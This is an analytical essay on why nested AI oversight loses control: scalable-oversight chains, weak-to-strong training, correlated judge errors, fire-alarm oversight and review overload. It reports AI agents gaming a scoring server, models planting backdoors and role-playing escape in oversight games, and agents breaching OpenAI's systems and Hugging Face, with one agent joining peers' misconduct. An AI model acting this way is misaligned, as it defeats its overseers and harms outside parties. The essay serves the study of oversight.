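Even ordinary hierarchies lose some of their leaders' intent at each level. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, assumed that each layer of a company carries out only a fraction α of what the layer above intended, so a fraction αᵏ remains after k layers. If every layer achieves 90%, then 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the original intent remains after five layers.

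Williamson used this to explain why companies don't grow forever. A manager can oversee only so many people, so a growing company has to add layers. Suppose its workers would produce goods worth twice their wages if they did exactly what top management intended, and managers' pay adds 18% to the wage bill. With five layers, the company earns 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 times its workers' wages and spends about the same amount, so it barely breaks even and would lose money with a sixth layer.

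Mookherjee (2009) points out in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of this literature, that the model does not explain where the loss comes from. Williamson was motivated by Frederic Bartlett's psychology experiments, in which people passed on a story or a drawing one after another. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat. The message can change in this way even when everyone in the chain is honest and diligent.

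When the problem is laziness, losses don't necessarily accumulate across layers of supervision. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) showed that the number of layers in a hierarchy doesn't limit its size if employees can't tell when a supervisor is watching. Supervisors also face unpredictable checks, as the auditors in Gujarat did, so each layer keeps the one below it working. If employees know when someone is watching, they can work only then, and the shortfall grows with each layer.

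This more hopeful result depends on supervisors honestly reporting what they see. Economists, starting with Jean Tirole in 1986, have since studied collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise. Honest reporting and the absence of collusion are both doubtful for AI systems, which can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may collude with copies of themselves.

### How many steps to take

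To work out whether small steps help, researchers need a way to turn a difference in ability into a chance of success. Chess players use Elo scores for this. If one player's score is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Two sides with equal scores each win half the time. If one side's score is 400 points higher, that side wins ten games out of eleven.

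*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to evade it. In a chain, every overseer has to win its game, because a system that evades its overseer will go on to supervise the next one. If the game favors neither side when their skills are equal, splitting a skill gap into smaller steps lowers the chance of success. An overseer facing a gap of 200 Elo points wins 24% of the time, so two such steps succeed only 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a single step of 400.

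Splitting the gap can help when the rules favour the overseer. A tax inspector doesn't have to be as clever as a tax evader if she can demand the bank records. Suppose an oversight procedure is worth 300 points to the overseer, and the gap between the people at the start of the chain and the system at the end is 400 points. With n equal steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

[1 + 10^((400/n − 300)/400)]^(−n).

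| Steps | Overseer's position at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 points behind | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 100 points ahead | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 200 points ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 260 points ahead | 82% | 13% |

Shorter steps are easier, but each additional step is another opportunity to fail. In this example, two steps work best. Engels and colleagues also show that when the rules overwhelmingly favour the overseer, the best chain has about one step for every 174 points of the gap.

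Even the best chain in the table fails more often than it succeeds. To succeed 99% of the time across the same gap, the procedure would have to be worth about 1,120 points to the overseer. Developers would also have to repeat the process for new systems. With a 99% success rate each time, the chance of at least one failure would exceed 50% at the 69th repetition.

These calculations assume that the steps are independent. If they are not, two steps that each succeed 64% of the time could both succeed anywhere from 28% to 64% of the time. The rate would be 64% if the same circumstances made both steps easy or both hard. The chain would succeed less than 41% of the time, the rate for independent steps, if success at the first step tended to make the second harder. This could happen if, for example, the first overseer approved a system with a small flaw that made it a poor judge of the next one.

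### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues estimated how much real procedures favour the overseer by having language models play four games against one another. Each model received one score as an overseer and another as an evader. They then compared these scores with the model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

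They expected each score to follow a line with a plateau at either end. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't play the game at all, and above a higher level g₂ it already plays perfectly. In between, its score is

E = E₁ + m(g − g₁),

where E₁ is the score on the lower plateau and m is how much each point of general ability adds. They tested this on a simple counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who knows to aim for 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose after reaching any of them, so extra intelligence stops helping. The models' results broadly followed the expected shape, with some exceptions among the weaker ones.

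In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the two debaters are the evaders. In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Backdoor Code, one model must hide a fault in a program and another must decide whether the program contains one. Wargames is a role-played story about an AI system that tries to escape from its company, and another model narrates and decides what happens.

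| Game | How scores changed with general ability | Estimated success of the best chain at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improved, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improved, escaping systems did not | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is by far the highest, but it is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games, an overseer who acts at random almost never wins, and the estimates are not far from the 9% that a weaker player would manage in a game that favors neither side.

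The chances generally fall further as the gap grows beyond 400. In debate, Mafia and Wargames, adding more steps works best. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and a single step is best again for larger ones. The saboteurs gain more than the overseers from each increase in ability, so they overtake them at high levels, and dividing the gap no longer helps.

That result may reflect competence at coding more than skill at deception. More capable models produced more backdoors that worked, but the working backdoors were no harder to detect. Models in late 2026 can probably write working code for such exercises nearly every time, in which case the saboteurs' advantage may have stopped growing.

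Engels and colleagues calculated these results from lines fitted to single games, without running any of the chains, and assumed that the lines continue without reaching a plateau. The models they used, none newer than early 2025, covered a range of only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so even a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and the models were evasive only because they were instructed to be. In 12% of the Wargames transcripts, the AI system tried to manipulate the same stock character, a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma.

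More fundamentally, the calculation leaves out how trust passes from one overseer to the next. It assumes that an overseer that wins a step gains a stronger system it can trust. But catching a saboteur's backdoor only shows that the system is a saboteur. Someone still has to produce a trustworthy system of that strength, and the weaker overseer would have to help train it.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

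Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, carried out the first large test of this at OpenAI. They trained a small model to do a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

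(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

A student can outdo its supervisor because it already has a lot of knowledge from earlier training and can learn which task to perform even from faulty labels. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. But when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task is the closest to oversight because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

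Students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues reduced this by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works well when the student knows better than its supervisor, but an overseer without the correct answers can't tell whether the student knows better or has confidently learned the wrong thing.

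The researchers also tested a chain, placing two models of intermediate size between supervisor and student. This helped with chess puzzles, where students had recovered less of the performance gap as it widened. It made little difference on the language tasks and none on the chatbot preferences, where the size of the gap had not been the main problem.

Supervising systems that surpass people may be harder than these experiments suggest. The strong models had been trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks well, but no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability. A very capable student may also be better at predicting its supervisor's mistakes, and so learn to give the answers people would accept instead of the right ones. *Trust Functions* (2026), which tries to identify which of a weak supervisor's labels are correct, notes that results still fall short of training on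 correct answers. Errors can also do far more damage when the student faces cases unlike those it trained on.

### AI agents take over the research

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a large improvement on this problem. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models on a set of chatbot preferences. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the same problem for five more days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap.

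The agents' methods were less successful elsewhere. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems but 47% on code, which was still about twice what the researchers' methods achieved. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics and made the student worse on code. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems that train its commercial models, it found no significant improvement.

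Anthropic's summary calls the method tested on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, shows that it had recovered 78% on the small models, while a different method had recovered 97%. On Sonnet 4 it added half a point, which could have been chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think they may have failed to draw out what the larger model knew, because they asked it only to choose between A and B without reasoning first. A single attempt with one method can't establish that the approach fails at scale, but it gives no reason to expect the 97% to carry over.

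The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the supervisor. Another was supposed to have the student judge whether programs were correct, but ran the programs instead. Agents could submit answers to a scoring server without limit, so some changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

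The whole experiment relied on ground truth, because the agents improved their methods by repeatedly checking a score that Anthropic calculated from the correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues hope that a method that works on many tasks with known answers could then supervise tasks without them. That plan is reasonable, but a failure like the poor transfer to code and to Sonnet 4 would go unnoticed on a task nobody can score. In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on tests for problems such as deception and flattery, but Claude again worked towards scores on public benchmarks.

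The agents did best when each began from a different suggestion, such as changing the weight given to some of the examples. Without these suggestions, the nine copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Systems with the same ideas may also overlook the same mistakes, which is a more serious problem when one of them supervises another.

### Errors that overseer and overseen share

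An Elo score measures how capable an overseer is, but not which mistakes it makes. An overseer with the same blind spots as the system it oversees will miss the errors it is supposed to catch. Adding more overseers with those blind spots won't help, just as it doesn't help to add journal reviewers who all miss the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random errors would coincide only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

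Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade the others. The graders were too generous to models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They were too harsh on stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong when those answers differed from their own. In nested oversight, a weaker system judges a stronger one at every link. A procedure such as debate might help by persuading the overseer to change its answer, but an overseer that simply compares the work with its own answer will mark down the stronger system's correct answers wherever the two disagree.

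In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure of similarity that allows for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The similar models were often more accurate, which explains part of the correlation, but the bias remained for all nine judges after adjustment for accuracy.

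Weak-to-strong training also helped less when the supervisor and student were more similar. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and the student's improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Students seem to improve partly by learning things that their supervisors know and they do not. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

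Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

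They translate the correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For these three models, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4. This measures how strong the judges' agreement is as evidence, not how accurate a majority vote will be. Some of the correlation may also come from mistakes in the answer key, because every good judge would appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels changed the correlation very little for ten judgments from weaker models, but wrong labels would matter more for judges that are rarely wrong.

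Choosing an overseer from a different company does not solve the problem. On the same test, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). A different type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to make decisions and found that their errors were correlated too. Possible reasons include similar training, a shared tendency to read instructions too literally, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the answers.

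Weaker models make more distinctive mistakes. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised that to 3.8. The larger group's majority vote was slightly more accurate than that of the six, but on one of the two datasets the three strongest models did better on their own.

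According to the Elo calculation, nested oversight works better with short steps when the procedure gives the overseer an advantage. But a short step pairs two systems of similar ability, which are more likely to share errors. A longer step makes the overseer more independent but less competent. No one has measured the best compromise, which probably varies by task.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known answers, and Hossain and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the judges share. People could do both for the first links of a chain. For later links, they would need examples that are as hard as the work but have answers they can be sure of, such as programs with planted faults or theorems with formal proofs.

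## Waiting for others to raise the alarm

An overseer who can't examine the work herself, or appoint someone who can, may still learn about failures from the people harmed or from employees who saw them happen. A city council, for example, doesn't ride every bus, but it hears from passengers when one fails to arrive.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies. In a *police patrol*, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. With a *fire alarm*, it creates procedures that let citizens and interest groups discover what an agency is doing, object, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. One example is a law that makes agencies publish draft rules and lets affected companies sue. McCubbins and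 Schwartz argued that scholars who accused Congress of neglecting its duty to oversee agencies had overlooked fire alarms.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, 50 of them bad, and a committee's staff have time to read 200 files. If they choose files at random, they would find one bad decision on average. If instead a fifth of the people harmed complain, along with 100 people who have no good reason to, the staff can read all 110 complaints and find ten. The complainants do most of the searching, with their own time and money. Members of Congress also have more to gain from helping an angry constituent than from reading files about decisions nobody complained about.

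Alarms are especially attractive to a legislature with little expertise. A committee without a toxicologist can't tell from the file whether a pesticide limit is safe, but a farmers' group or a rival manufacturer can hire a toxicologist and bring the committee a specific objection to check. Complaints also help legislators who wrote a vague law find out what it means in practice.

A committee that waits for complaints will mostly find the mistakes that hurt organised groups, because people with lawyers and trade associations complain more effectively than people without them. It must also recognise false alarms. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) argues that legislators who know less than officials can still learn from an informant who shares their interests or would be penalised for misleading them. The effort of complaining also helps, because if a complaint takes 100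 hours of work and success is worth 1,000 hours to the complainant, only people who think they have at least a 10% chance of success will bother.

### What an alarm needs

Most harms are harder to report than a foul smell from a chemical plant. People who live nearby notice the smell, know where it comes from and risk little by phoning the council, and an inspector who doubts them can come and smell it.

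Asbestos can cause cancer decades after a worker breathes it in. By then the employer may have closed, and the worker may not know which of several jobs caused it. Volkswagen's diesel exhaust was spread so thinly over so many people that nobody with asthma could have traced an attack to one make of car. When a bank overcharges a million customers by two dollars each, it takes two million dollars, but each customer has little reason to spend an afternoon complaining.

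Some people never learn that anything happened to them. The tourists in Athens didn't know that their taxis had taken a detour, and people whose phone records the NSA searched couldn't complain to the surveillance court because they didn't know about the searches.

When only experts can recognise a harm, only experts can raise the alarm, and those who see it often work for the organisation causing it. They could lose their jobs by reporting it. If they do report it, the overseer may be unable to tell a conscientious engineer from one with a grudge. A wider expertise gap therefore makes alarms both rarer and harder to judge.

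### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on who raises the alarm comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), whose *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. They began with 2,171 lawsuits by investors and removed small companies and weak claims, which left 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. For each, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the chain of events that exposed it.

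| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Industry regulators (outside finance) | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The auditors and the SEC, whose job was to catch misleading accounts, together exposed 17% of the cases, the same share as employees, who mostly had no such duty. Weighting the cases by fines and settlements raised the journalists' share to 24%, so journalists seem to concentrate on the biggest frauds. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, although Sherron Watkins became famous as the whistleblower.

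Employees come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while an SEC lawyer has to search for it among thousands of companies. This access doesn't explain why some of them report it. Of the employees who reported fraud under their own names, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost important responsibilities as a result. Many said they wouldn't do it again. Auditors who exposed a client were also more likely to lose that client, whereas journalists who broke a story were more likely to move to a better job.

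Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where companies do a lot of business with the government, compared with 14% in other industries. An employee who expects to lose $1 million in earnings and sees a 10% chance of success would need a reward of over $10 million to expect a net gain. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average.

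The study leaves out frauds that nobody exposed and frauds that auditors prevented or quietly made companies correct, so it understates what auditors do. It may also understate the role of employees, since some may have secretly tipped off journalists. Auditors and regulators improved when Congress and the accounting profession demanded more of them. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24% and the SEC's from 5% to 10%. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the new legal protection for employees had any effect.

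### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier but hadn't understood where they would lead.

Around May 26, according to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but those on call advised that it didn't have to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, added restrictions and told the software's maker about the flaw. But incident-response leaders did not grasp how significant the agents' messages were, and evaluations resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI says its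 AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face detected them with software that uses language models to pick out suspicious activity. The company removed them, reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the attacker as an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose it was. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

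OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity within OpenAI led to another investigation. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI had now connected its agents to the break-in, nine days after it began and 55 days after OpenAI's own team first saw the agents misbehave. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that the FBI knew of the attack by then.

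The fire alarm only partly worked. Hugging Face could see the harm and was believed, but it could not trace the cause until OpenAI found the evidence on its own side. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and when commercial models refused to process the attack data, it ran an open model on its own machines. A small hospital would probably have noticed the harm later, or not at all.

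OpenAI's patrols had produced several warnings before the attack, and the company acknowledges that some of them could have led to an earlier response. But no one recognised what the warnings meant and stopped the work.

Journalists and insiders exposed another OpenAI incident, in which a swarm of agents targeted a wiki. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks but that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so, which does not fully address the claim about executives.

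Alarms can also reach legislators before any particular harm has occurred. In September, US lawmakers called for new rules after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned publicly that AI could escape human control, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of New York's City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills, asked Coxon to testify and urged other whistleblowers to come forward. McCubbins and Schwartz would expect a legislature without AI experts to behave much like this. But a council has much less to check when it investigates a forecast than when it investigates a break-in, where it can look at records.

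### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the details. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did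 not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak's account conflicts with this. He said that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

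Wang said the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain that she had received the access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and, when she opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes. They also deny leaking the story about Astra's design, which they say damaged their own work. They write that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while Korbak worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

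An outsider can't settle this without knowing what Korbak sent METR and what the rules were at the time. The two accounts may describe the same messages, which OpenAI could regard as a leak and Korbak as part of his work. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be useful whoever is right. Employees who don't know what got their colleagues fired may avoid telling evaluators things they are allowed to say. That would weaken outside audits, including METR's, as well as internal warnings.

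### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the developers of the most powerful models if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The developers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which roughly means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for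 reports.

Outside evaluators and journalists are not on that list, so the act's whistleblower rule does not cover a conversation with METR. The rule may also fail to protect someone who reports a gradual loss of monitoring, which is serious but hard to present as a specific danger.

In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They can go straight to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities don't act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes them has to prove it had another reason. But the directive works through the national laws of member states, so it offers less to researchers in San Francisco, where much of the relevant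 work happens.

Both laws make it easier for people to win a case after being dismissed, but neither provides a reward. They may not persuade many more people to speak up, because in the American fraud cases rewards seemed to matter and protection had no visible effect.

### When few people are left inside

Human insiders are a safeguard partly because there are many of them. If n employees can each see a problem and each has an independent chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

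1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each employee independently has a 5% chance of reporting a problem, the chance that at least one will is 99.4% among a hundred employees but only 40% among ten. A company that gives most of its research to AI systems could therefore lose this safeguard even if its remaining staff were as brave as before, and they would also see less of the work.

AI agents could report problems. They have no mortgage or career to protect, and they see more of one another's work than any person does. If each of a hundred agents independently had a 5% chance of reporting a problem, the chance of at least one report would be 99.4%. But a hundred copies of one model may all make the same choice, which would keep the chance near 5%. In the Hugging Face attack, at least one agent treated its peers' misconduct as a reason to join in. Developers could train agents to report, but tests with planted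 misconduct might not show how the agents respond to real misconduct.

Separate monitoring systems may be more dependable. The evaluations had not been using the automatic reviewer from OpenAI's commercial products, but when OpenAI ran it on some records of the attack, it found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Such a reviewer is a patrol, and the company that runs it also decides what happens to its findings, because federal rules in the United States are so light that companies largely choose when to report worrying behaviour, as Axios notes. People outside the company will still notice if an AI system breaks into their computers, but not if it quietly spoils a safety experiment inside the company. In that case, the alert has to reach an employee who has time to read it and the authority to stop the work.

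## When output grows faster than reviewers can read it

AI systems can produce so much work that even an overseer who understands all of it has little time for each item. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week reviewing 40 changes to a program, or half an hour on each. One change in ten contains a bug, and her chance of finding it within t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/30).

If a reviewer spends half an hour on each change and finds 63% of the bugs, she misses about 1.5 of the four that arrive each week. If the number of changes rises eightfold while her hours stay the same, she has less than four minutes for each, finds 12% of the bugs, and misses about 28 of the 32 that now arrive each week. The number of missed bugs has grown nineteenfold, more than twice as much as output, although the changes are no harder to understand and she is as skilled as before.

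The formula overestimates how many bugs hurried reviewers find because it assumes they start finding them at once. If the engineer needs ten minutes to work out what a change is for, a four-minute review will find almost no bugs. She can still approve the change, and her approval will look the same in the records as one that followed half an hour of work.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, argues that the volume of output could overwhelm human oversight of AI research long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. The best evidence of how shrinking review time affects experts comes from the US patent office.

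### Patent examiners with less time

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, partly by searching earlier patents and publications for anything similar. US examiners have had an average of about 19 hours for each application, including the search and the correspondence with the applicant. They get less time as they are promoted, and an examiner near the top grade gets roughly half as long as a beginner for the same kind of application. Time pressure favours the applicant, because the examiner must grant the patent unless she can find and explain grounds for rejecting it.

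Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) used records of about 1.4 million patent applications to compare individual examiners before and after promotion, so that differences between strict and lenient examiners would not distort the results. After promotions that cut their time per application, examiners cited less earlier work, made fewer rejections for obviousness, which are time-consuming, and granted more patents. They estimated that if every examiner had as much time as those in a junior grade, the patent office's grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or nearly a fifth.

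A higher grant rate could also mean that experienced examiners had stopped rejecting good inventions. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at how foreign patent offices had treated the same inventions. By that measure, the additional American patents were below average in quality.

Besides changing the time allowed, promotion brings higher pay and, in the senior grades, the authority to sign decisions without a supervisor's approval, so lack of time may not explain the whole effect. But the examiners' scrutiny fell even as they gained experience, which should have made them better at spotting weak applications.

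The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that quick examination was sensible because few patents matter commercially, and courts can study those few carefully. Frakes and Wasserman later calculated that giving examiners more time would save more in litigation and application costs than the extra time would cost. Lemley's argument also depends on a slower check following the quick one. A faulty change to a running computer system can do damage within minutes, whereas a bad patent may sit unused for years before anyone sues over it.

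### AI-written code and the people who check it

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But quantity still matters to reviewers, because unnecessary lines also take time to read.

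Other companies report similar shares. Bodkin and colleagues cite 80% for OpenAI and 75% for Google. Google's share was about half in an earlier report.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive AI agents at the company worked 6 hours for every hour worked by employees in August 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a ratio of 3.1 to 1 for its research organisation in mid-August. Before June, OpenAI's agents had worked fewer hours in total than its researchers. The two ratios cover different groups of staff and agents, so they don't show which company has automated more.

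Wilmers and colleagues also estimated that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read what their agents produce. The company now regards human attention as the bottleneck, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for people. That figure probably exaggerates the problem because, as Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, it counts agents left idle overnight as waiting for people.

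Staff have responded partly by using agents to manage other agents. According to Neely, the share of Anthropic's agent sessions spent on this "meta work" rose from 10% to 22% in six months. It includes writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. The increase doesn't show that people spent twice as much of their own time on checking, and some of it may be AI systems checking work that no person will read.

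People still intervene often. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But people can intervene without reading the code. A researcher can see that a program has crashed, tell the agent to fix it and move on. Bodkin and colleagues note that the statistic doesn't separate these interventions from ones based on understanding.

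Accounts from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that some people there have largely stopped reading code. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, thought that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in July that the company had reached a stage of AI adoption in which people manage agents only by exception. These are individual accounts, and neither company publishes figures on how much of its AI-written code a person has read.

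### Code review in open-source projects

Open-source projects leave a public record of who reviewed what. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 AI-related code repositories belonging to 224 organisations on GitHub. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The repositories merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per quarter. By the end of the second period, about 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI tools, such as a note that Claude Code had written them. The true share is higher because many tools leave no trace.

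They treated 42 high-volume accounts separately. Each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which usually requires automation.

| Pull requests | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
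| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The review columns give the share of merged pull requests that at least one person other than the author reviewed. For ordinary pull requests without detected AI use, that share stayed near 80% throughout, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Comment rates were lower still for pull requests with detected AI use. A steady share of reviewed pull requests therefore does not by itself show that oversight kept up.

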